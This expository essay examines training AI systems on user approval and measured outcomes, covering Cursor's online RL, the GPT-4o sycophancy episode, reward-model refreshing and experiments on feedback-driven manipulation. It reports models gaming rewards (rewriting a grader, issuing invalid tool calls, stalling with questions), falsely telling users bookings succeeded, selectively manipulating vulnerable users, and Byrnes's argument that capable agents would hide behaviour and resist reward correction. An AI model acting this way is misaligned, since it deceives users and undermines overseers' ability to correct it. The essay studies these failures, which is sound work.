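A larger model might judge itself better. *Evo-Harness* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which is far more capable than Qwen3-0.6B, although the agent stored its lessons as text instead of updating its weights. After a failed task, the agent wrote down a lesson, when to apply it, and the evidence for it. The same model then compared these draft lessons with the existing notes and added, merged, revised or dropped them.

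The researchers varied where the feedback came from. CL-Bench has 1,899 reasoning tasks, and SWE-bench Lite has 300 real problems reported in Python projects. The table gives the percentage of each benchmark's tasks solved.

| Feedback | CL-Bench | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 29.5 | 63.7 |
| The agent's own judgment | 28.0 | 61.7 |
| Success or failure only | 29.9 | 67.3 |
| Detailed diagnostics, such as error messages | 34.0 | 67.0 |

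The agent did slightly worse when it learned from its own judgment than when it didn't learn at all. On SWE-bench Lite, it solved six fewer of the 300 problems, while learning from whether the project's tests passed helped it solve eleven more. These differences are small, but they go in the same direction on both benchmarks. The feedback had to come from something other than the agent's own opinion, but not necessarily from running a program. On CL-Bench, it came from a judge that graded answers against a rubric.

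This agent's errors have different effects from those in WebShop because it writes lessons about failures. It only misses a lesson when it misclassifies a failure as a success, but the opposite error makes it write a rule against something that worked. This is milder than imitating failures, which may be why performance fell by a couple of points instead of collapsing.

### Taking rewards from measured outcomes

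If users can't tell whether a task succeeded, a system could wait and measure what happened. Kongsilp proposes learning from what people do, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking. A passenger who thanks the railway assistant today may find out in three weeks that the company has rejected her claim, and the rejection is better evidence of whether the task succeeded than her thanks.

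In the best-known proposal of this kind, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They object to "human prejudgement", where an expert judges an action before its consequences are known. An agent trained on these judgements can't discover better strategies that the expert wouldn't recognise as better.

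They would replace these judgments with grounded rewards, which come from the agent's environment. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too. For example, someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty is reporting the recipe's actual result, while an expert who approves the recipe is only predicting it.

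An agent that pursued one such number would be hard to direct, so Silver and Sutton let the user shape the reward. The user states a goal g, such as getting fitter. A neural network with adjustable settings φ then combines the measurements m into a reward r_φ(m, g). Learning happens at two levels:

- At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy π_φ that brings the highest expected r_φ(m, g).
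- At the upper level, the system adjusts φ so that users are more satisfied with what π_φ does.

If a fitness assistant's reward counts only steps and its user complains of exhaustion, the system could give more weight to sleep. The user wouldn't have to judge each piece of advice, and a little feedback could direct a great deal of learning. Silver and Sutton think this would allow a badly chosen reward to be corrected gradually, before it did much harm, but they say perfect alignment isn't guaranteed. They only sketch the idea and report no experiment with it.

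For the railway, this would remove the false refund promise if the reward depended on whether claims succeeded, but somebody would have to choose the measurements well. Kongsilp's true-outcome judge accepted any purchase that scored at least half marks, and the agent learned to buy quickly without learning to choose better products. The upper level still depends on what users notice. A customer who believes the airline has cancelled her flights has no reason to ask for a different reward.

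### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that text is enough for open-ended learning, agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents of this kind are likely to become very powerful, but he objects to how they would be rewarded. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that a capable enough agent would satisfy any measurement used as its reward in ways nobody wanted. For example, an agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the result of a Spanish exam in five years' time could bribe the examiner.

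He thinks letting users adjust the reward doesn't help, because every available combination of measurements has some fault of this kind. Adding human satisfaction to the reward only gives the agent a reason to pressure or manipulate people into reporting satisfaction.

His argument depends on how capable the agent is. Developers can now watch what an agent does, switch it off and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while, but to fail once an agent can plan around the people who might correct it. Such an agent would have a reason to hide its behaviour or prevent a change to φ, because the change would interfere with pursuing its current reward. He sees this as ordinary planning, like packing a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed.

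Silver had partly anticipated the objection in a podcast interview. He used the old example of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. He suggested that a system that responded to human distress would change course when the paperclips began to upset people, but added that much research remained to be done. Byrnes answers that such an agent could also reduce the signs of distress by coercing or altering the people who show them.

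Before replying to Byrnes on X in April 2025, Sutton had questioned the assumption that AI systems always need the same goals as people. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a 2023 conference that people with different goals live together peacefully and that some AI systems could do the same, though he made an exception for things like self-driving cars. Sutton was disputing how much alignment matters, and his argument doesn't supply the reward function that Byrnes asks for.

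In the comments under Byrnes's post, one commenter thought that agents that cheat on their rewards would also be bad at useful work, so developers would have to solve the problem before such agents became dangerous. Byrnes disagreed, because a developer could give people a reward button and tell them to press it only once they were sure the work had succeeded. For example, an agent told to earn a billion dollars would get its reward after the money had arrived and passed an inspection. This could make agents very profitable without making them safe, because the agent's goal would still be to get the button pressed.

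He also said the button would fail even earlier for research on AI alignment, because people can find a wrong argument convincing and press the button anyway. The commenter replied that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. That is clearly true for a purchase or a bank balance, but it was false for the airline customer, even though her task was far simpler than alignment research.

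Byrnes's objection is strong against the proposal as a general plan for very capable agents, because nothing in the sketch would stop an agent from interfering with its own correction. The objection is much weaker for a railway assistant that gets part of its reward from settled claims. Such an assistant can learn to satisfy a bad measurement, but the company can notice and change it.

### Strengthening the people who judge

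Measured outcomes still leave people to choose the measurements and notice when they mislead. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers should study and strengthen human judgment itself. Alignment training depends on it at every stage, they say, from choosing data to overseeing finished systems, yet its psychology has received little attention. They identify five limits, and the railway has an example of each:

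- Judgments are biased and vary with context. A passenger stranded at York may rate a correct refusal more harshly than she would at home.
- People hold conflicting values. Some passengers want a full explanation and others want one line.
- Attention is limited. A clerk can look up dozens of bookings in a day but not tens of thousands.
- People find it hard to work out what would have happened otherwise. A clerk who takes over a conversation can't tell whether the assistant would have recovered.
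- People can't verify work that needs expertise they lack. Most passengers don't know the refund rules.

The τ²-bench failures where customers thanked the agent don't quite fit this list. Those customers could have seen that their flights were still booked by looking at the booking, which takes no special expertise. In cases like this, a company can easily improve its users' judgment by showing them the record before asking for their opinion.

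The other limits are harder to remove. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that people are fast becoming the weakest part of oversight as AI systems produce longer and more complex work. People make mistakes under time pressure, and training then builds those mistakes into the model. One response is to have AI help people judge, but how much this helps depends on whether the person and the AI make different mistakes. If a clerk and an AI checker each miss 20% of false promises, together they miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they overlook the same ones.

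*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) casts doubt on whether existing methods can handle such overlap. It argues that human approval doesn't indicate that an answer is correct on tasks that are hard to check, so training directly on approval isn't enough. One alternative is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, but the paper finds no good method in debate for combining pieces of evidence that may share the same error. Kongsilp's readers had a version of this problem. The later two each learned from the labels of a larger model that often mistook polite disappointment for approval, so asking that model for a second opinion would probably have repeated many of the same mistakes.

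## How learning from approval goes wrong

Because training makes accepted failures more likely, a judge's rare mistake can turn into the model's usual behaviour.

### Reward, approval and benefit

Let B be how much a response benefits a person, A how much the person approves of it, and R the reward that the training software computes. Then

R = B + (A − B) + (R − A).

The term A − B is the approval error, where the person likes something that doesn't benefit them. The term R − A is the scoring error, where the software incorrectly estimates what the person likes. Training raises R, but we can't tell from R alone which term an increase came from.

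Users usually approve of answers that benefit them, or learning from users wouldn't work. Suppose the railway assistant has three ways to answer the passenger who isn't entitled to a refund. The scores out of ten are invented.

| Reply | Approval | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Curt, correct refusal | 3 | 6 |
| Kind, correct refusal with an explanation | 6 | 8 |
| Kind, false promise | 9 | 1 |

An assistant that mostly gives curt refusals first learns to be kind, which raises both approval and benefit. But if it also makes occasional false promises, further training will favour them. Approval then keeps rising while benefit falls from 8 to 1, so a company that tracks only approval sees steady improvement.

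*Controllable AI* (2026) describes a coding experiment in which the model could rewrite the program that graded it. The model tried this from the start and failed, went back to solving the tasks, and returned to cheating once cheating earned more reward than getting better at them. Good behaviour early in training is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave later.

Feedback gaming means learning to get good feedback without doing what people meant to reward. A model can learn to do this without any intention to deceive, simply by occasionally trying a gaming response and getting a high reward for it.

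### Cursor's loop

Tab, Cursor's edit-suggestion model, is a case where approval works well. A wrong suggestion is distracting, so Tab needs to know when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

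0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so Tab does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance.

The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If Tab had as many chances to make suggestions as before, programmers accepted about the same number (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the improvement in the acceptance rate therefore came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

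It is harder to score Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks. Each cycle of its training has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of programmers' interactions with the current version.
2. Its software turns their reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, and Cursor releases it if nothing has got significantly worse.

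The five-hour cycle keeps nearly all the data on-policy. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which different users got different versions over the same period. After this training, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but at Cursor's pace they can add up. The test measures much the same reactions that the training uses, so it can't reveal an approval error.

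Composer also found two ways to score well without helping. The first involved tool calls, the commands it issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The incentive resembles Tab's, where doing nothing earns zero, which is better than making a suggestion with a negative expected reward. But a programmer who has asked Composer for a change still needs it, while they can easily do without a Tab suggestion. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking. Without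 a correction, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Both exploits were scoring errors. No programmer had approved of a broken tool call. The software simply didn't count it.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real programmers are trying to get something done and will object to cheating, so each exploit becomes in effect "a bug report".

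The argument has some force, because a simulated programmer wouldn't have minded waiting for the edit. But it assumes that the reward captures what users want. Jackson and colleagues state this condition themselves, and it is in doubt when a model games its reward. Their example of the needless questions doesn't support the argument very well either, since they credit monitoring with the discovery and don't mention complaints.

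Users can only object to failures they notice. Composer gets feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit works but contains a security hole, the programmer keeps it, and the reward updates the model's weights long before anyone finds the hole. The airline customers in Kongsilp's experiment, who thanked an agent that hadn't cancelled their flights, would not have filed a bug report.

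Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because people will judge a finished result. However, a single verdict on a long job hides small faults. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor found that one call to a nonexistent tool, among hundreds of valid calls, hardly changed the final reward. To correct such errors, it used a form of self-distillation at the faulty step alone, with a hint, such as a list of the available tools, in place of the user's next message. This works for a missing tool because the software reports the error, but a security hole triggers no such report.

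### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

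OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing how signals are weighted can make a model more flattering even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the main signal and 3 points higher on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 1 point lower overall (−1.6 + 0.6). With equal weights, it scores half a point higher (−1.0 + 1.5), so training starts to favor flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published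 the real ones.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, users liked the new model. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users were also more likely to return daily with the winning candidate, known internally as HH.

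Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but in both, OpenAI followed the favourable numbers rather than its testers' impressions.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

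Users exposed this failure quickly, as one would expect from Cursor's argument, but the users in the A/B test had preferred the same model. They were reacting to answers about their own ideas, and praise for one's own idea is hard to recognise as flattery. The pattern became obvious only after people publicly ridiculed an extreme case.

A milder case of sycophancy lasted longer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept that version to avoid losing its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

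If earlier versions had the same fault, the thumbs reward can't have been the only cause. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. People chose early versions that relied heavily on these choices, even though those versions showed little improvement in science or reasoning.

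### What OpenAI changed, and what followed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would announce even small updates.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help with answers that people come to regret, but not necessarily with flattery. HH had done well on daily return, which is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Daily return doesn't distinguish people who come back because they are getting useful work done from people who have become dependent on praise.

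The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, because HH was the default for only a few days and the conversations stretched over months. But they show how serious the risks can be when a chatbot validates whatever a user says.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. So a developer can reduce the problem substantially when it tries.

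OpenAI was still under pressure to please users, some of whom found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI later moved to retire GPT-4o, a small group of users begged Altman to keep it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had considered users' liking for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and 5.2. A warm model can still tell people they are wrong, but users' ratings are a poor way to check that it does.

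### A controlled experiment

OpenAI changed many things at once, so its case can't isolate the effect of training on approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried to do that with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already been through safety training, and put it in four kinds of conversation:

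- People described a harmful habit, such as gambling or heavy drinking, and wanted encouragement.
- People asked for a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error that they couldn't see.
- People asked whether to try something risky for the first time.
- People asked political questions that gave away their own opinions.

Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both with KTO, a method that uses individual examples labeled good or bad instead of pairs. They repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

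Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The model encouraged the habits, agreed with extreme political views and left out the drawbacks of risky choices. When a booking failed, it told the customer the booking had succeeded, questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or carried on as if nothing had happened. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2 (up to 27 billion parameters), also learned to behave harmfully.

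In these runs, every user gave feedback that a model could game. That is plausible for the bookings, where nobody can see the error. It is less plausible for the conversations about habits, because plenty of people would rate honest advice more highly. So the researchers repeated the habit conversations with mixed groups of users. Even when only 2% of users gave feedback that could be gamed, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

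A small minority of users can have this effect because the model can treat them differently from everyone else. Suppose encouragement gains *a* points of approval from a gameable user and loses *b* points from anyone else, and a share *v* of users is gameable. A model that treats everybody alike gains from encouragement only if *va* > (1 − *v*)*b*. If *v* is 2%, *a* must be more than 49 times *b*. A model that can tell the two groups apart can encourage only the gameable users, so it gains whenever *a* is positive, however small *v* is.

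Selecting examples by rating adds to this. The positive examples are the top-rated sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations, so if gameable users gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of those examples while making up only 2% of users. Something similar can happen with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, because the few people who give them aren't a random sample.

The model could easily recognise gameable users in these conversations because their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues replaced these descriptions with an arbitrary difference in favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. They also tried identical opening messages, so that the model had to tell users apart from the conversation itself. It then behaved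 harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

### How an average hides harm to 2% of users

Suppose an update makes 98% of users slightly better off, by g each, and 2% worse off, by h each. The average benefit changes by

0.98g − 0.02h,

which is positive as long as h is less than 49g. Each vulnerable user could lose 49 times what everyone else gains before the average fell at all.

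Average approval can even rise when a model harms people, because the people harmed may rate it more highly. If the 2% who are harmed raise their rating from 5 to 9 and everyone else's rating stays the same, the average goes up by 0.08. In an A/B test, this would look like a small improvement.

Reading samples of conversations is safer, but the samples have to be large. Someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no one from the 2%, and the chance of missing a smaller group is much higher. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A sample of 100 would miss that group 93% of the time, and the harm to each of them could be more than 1,400 times the gain to each other user without lowering the average. A company has to look for such users specifically, which requires some idea of who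 they might be.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Their most harmful models often scored about the same as before training, and when 2% of users could be manipulated into giving approval, the scores showed no difference at all. The test questions contained none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

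### Mitigations that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have concluded that the safety examples had worked.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking task, the veto stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk customers out of booking instead. This is harder to detect because a remark that discourages a booking, such as one about the weather in New York, looks harmless by itself.

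Vetoes can fail even when they catch the worst examples, because they control which examples the model learns from but not how far it generalises from them. In the conversations about habits and politics, the vetoes removed much of the problematic material, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that got through.

Reading the model's reasoning also gave little protection. When the researchers let a trained model write out its thoughts before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so someone skimming those thoughts for bad intent would mostly have found concern for the user.

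All the users were simulated, and some of the settings were artificial, such as a booking tool that never works. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often it would in a real product. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others, with human evaluators, in which feedback training taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. That study supports the idea that feedback training can lead to manipulation, though the manipulation it found was less serious.

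El and Zou (2025) later found, in *Moloch's Bargain*, that misalignment emerged when they trained models to win over simulated audiences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with real participants in the United States, Britain and India, who had conversations with models about public policy, finance and health. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from whether people's beliefs and decisions changed, and the decisions had real stakes. These experiments are much closer to the tailored testing that Williams and colleagues called for. A company that trains on feedback would need to repeat such tests on its updated models and include the kinds of users its product might harm.

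### Deliberate corruption

Users in the cases so far gave honest feedback, but some people will give dishonest feedback to change what the model tells others. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user's votes could be enough to make a model repeat false claims to everyone, so pooling feedback from many users isn't a sufficient defence by itself. The obvious precautions are to limit how much any one account can contribute and to check factual claims before the model learns from them.

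### Refreshing the reward model

The main reply to these concerns is that developers can collect new human comparisons as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. This lets them correct the reward model's mistakes before the model has exploited them for long.

A reward model goes out of date quickly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators compared replies, and Meta retrained its reward model as new batches of comparisons came in. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators who had themselves chatted with the characters; guessing would agree 50% of the time.

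| Reward model's data ends | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| October | 63.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 52.1 |
| November | 64.5 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| December | 64.4 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 66.9 |

September's reward model was no better than guessing on October's batch of comparisons. Each retraining restored accuracy on the new batch without reducing it on the older ones. Accuracy could have dropped even if people's preferences hadn't changed, because the replies they were comparing came from a changing model and the product was gaining new features.

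Version 12 overfitted its reward despite regular retraining. The reward model trained on user traffic scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, the share of users engaging hardly changed, and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had also started using far more emojis.

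Meta now treats a gap between the two reward models as a warning and tries to keep the win rate below 65%. The next three versions did better. The 65% threshold is based mainly on one failure, so it may not work elsewhere. Comparing reward models trained on different data is still a sensible check, because the models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated repeated retraining in a setting where they knew the right answer. A large reward model labelled pairs of replies in place of people, and a much smaller reward model learned from those labels. They then trained a language model to score highly on the smaller reward model. They repeated this cycle four times, using new replies from the latest language model.

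In the first round, too much training made the large reward model's scores for the replies collapse, while the small reward model's scores stayed high. By the fourth round this no longer happened, and the two models' scores agreed much more closely. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained whatever the researchers tried.

The most reliable method was to keep all the old comparisons and restart the language model from its original version in every round. When each round continued from the previous round's model, a model that had learned to exploit its reward was hard to correct, even with a better reward model. So in a product that keeps updating the same weights, correcting the reward may not undo what the model has already learned from the faulty one. Restarting avoids this but discards some of what the model has learned, and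 doing it every five hours would be expensive.

Keeping all the old comparisons worked partly because the simulated people never changed their preferences. Real users' tastes can shift. *Controllable AI* describes a method that gives comparisons less weight as they age, and reports that it still works well where standard DPO gets worse.

Refreshing the reward model mainly corrects scoring errors. If people prefer flattery, new comparisons teach the reward model that preference more accurately. Wolf and colleagues' simulation can't show this problem, because its large reward model defines what is good, so scoring errors are the only kind it contains. Meta could have missed the problem too, because it judged its versions mainly by engagement. It could see that version 12 had failed to engage people, but it would have counted a version that engaged them through flattery as a success.

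Collecting a thousand more comparisons from the railway's passengers would only confirm that they like being promised a refund. Correcting an approval error requires judgments from better-informed people, such as the clerk, or verified outcomes instead of judgments.

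## When the model changes the people who guide it

A better-informed judge is useful only while her standards are independent of the model. Suppose the railway's clerk reviews the assistant's drafts every day for a year. In January she strikes out "you will probably get your money back", because most refund claims fail. The phrase keeps appearing, she gets used to it, and by autumn she leaves it in. She now approves more drafts, but they may be no better than before.

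Human grounding treats people's reactions as evidence about what would serve them. But using a model for a long time can change what people believe, want and accept, and their reactions then partly reflect the model's influence.

### Satisfaction can rise for two reasons

Let hₜ be the clerk's state of mind after t months, and S(π, h) the satisfaction that a person in state h gets from model π. The rise in satisfaction since release has two parts:

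S(πₜ, hₜ) − S(π₀, h₀) = [S(πₜ, h₀) − S(π₀, h₀)] + [S(πₜ, hₜ) − S(πₜ, h₀)].

The first bracket is the model's improvement by the clerk's original standard, and the second is the effect of the change in her standard. Suppose her average rating rises from 6 to 8 over a year, but she would have given today's drafts a 5 a year ago. Then the model's change contributed −1 and her own change contributed +3. The company sees only the total of +2, because it can't find out how she would have rated today's drafts back then.

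*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) suggests how a chatbot might change the people who guide it. As the conversation history grows, the chatbot relies more on its earlier guesses about the user and less on the current message, yet the user finds it more and more understanding. People who dislike the guesses leave, and those who stay continue to shape the system. The proposal is conceptual and built around an invented scene in which a chatbot talks an exhausted employee into finishing a report, so it offers a mechanism to test but no evidence that the mechanism is common.

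### A reward that depends on the person

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same action in the same situation always gets the same reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write the reward as R_h(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, and h is the person's state, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The action also affects the person's next state, h′, through the probabilities T(s′, h′ | s, h, a).

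The same person can now score the same action differently depending on the state they are in. If no policy is best by the standards of every state the person could reach, somebody has to choose which state's standards to use.

In the paper's main example, a system either leaves Bob alone or shows him conspiracy theories. Seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and being left alone returns him to his natural state. He scores the actions as follows.

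| Bob's state | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times.

| Preferences used for scoring | Leave him alone three times | Show him theories three times | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
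| Current, at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show him theories |
| Final | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Show him theories |

If each step is scored by Bob's current preferences, influencing him scores lower than leaving him alone over two steps (0 against 20), but higher over three or more. If steps are scored by his final preferences, influencing him scores higher even over a single step, because the influenced Bob approves of what was done to him.

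Judging by initial preferences gives the answer most people would want for Bob. But Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged while she is tired, but is glad of it once she is energised. Judging by her initial preferences would rule out a change she might well welcome. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only these scores and transitions can both protect Bob and help Diana.

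Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF comes closest to scoring by final preferences, because people compare answers after reading them. The same seems true of learning from users. In an interaction (x, y, o), the response y has already affected the user by the time they give the reaction o. If the response persuades the passenger that it was good, the model gets the reward for a good response.

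As with flattery, fresh comparisons would only record the new preference: once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

### Other ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules, and each has a flaw. Even a rule based on a person's initial preferences can reward an AI for influencing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though the life would make him miserable. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps pushing after he has come to hate it.

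Another rule scores actions by the preferences the person would have developed without the AI. This avoids tying the AI to the person's initial preferences, but it gives the AI no credit for helping them develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. A stricter version forbids the AI from causing any change in how the person's preferences would have developed without it, and in most of the examples the only way to comply is to do nothing.

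Rewarding a model only for the next step removes the incentive for slow manipulation but not for clickbait, which gets rewarded immediately and erodes trust later. A longer horizon takes that loss of trust into account, but it also rewards influence that works slowly. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily faces the same trade-off.

A developer could also choose one state of the person as the right judge, such as the energised Diana. This works if the developer chooses well, but the dispute is over which state to choose. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. For both Bob and Diana, only doing nothing qualifies.

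So a developer has to either accept a very passive system or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are not entirely pessimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change even without a theory of how to do it.

### The lock-in hypothesis

When many people share a model, a change in one person's beliefs can spread to the others through it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

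In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Every round, each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The AI pools everyone's beliefs, giving each person's belief weight λ₁, and announces the result. People then give the announcement weight λ₂ and combine it with their own measurements. They mistakenly treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told the AI earlier, so they count their own beliefs twice. They then report the strengthened beliefs to the AI, which pools them again.

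Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂.

If this value is 1 or less, everyone's beliefs still converge on the truth. Above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Chance errors from the first rounds then outweigh everything learned later, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough to push the value above 1.

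How easy that condition is to meet depends on how the AI pools beliefs. If it gives each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. They also mention forces that their model leaves out, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from users.

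They next simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The agents took positions, on a scale from 0 to 1, on four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, a supposed expert, played by the same model, read all their opinions and broadcast a summary, and the agents revised their views. On every question they converged near one end of the scale. In one run, agents that started divided were bunched around 0.9 after 200 rounds. But the agents got no new evidence, and their instructions told them how much to trust the expert, so we can learn little from this about how people would behave.

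The third piece of evidence comes from about 838,000 WildChat conversations over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, on the theory that variety shrinks before beliefs lock in. They got mixed results:

- Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5.
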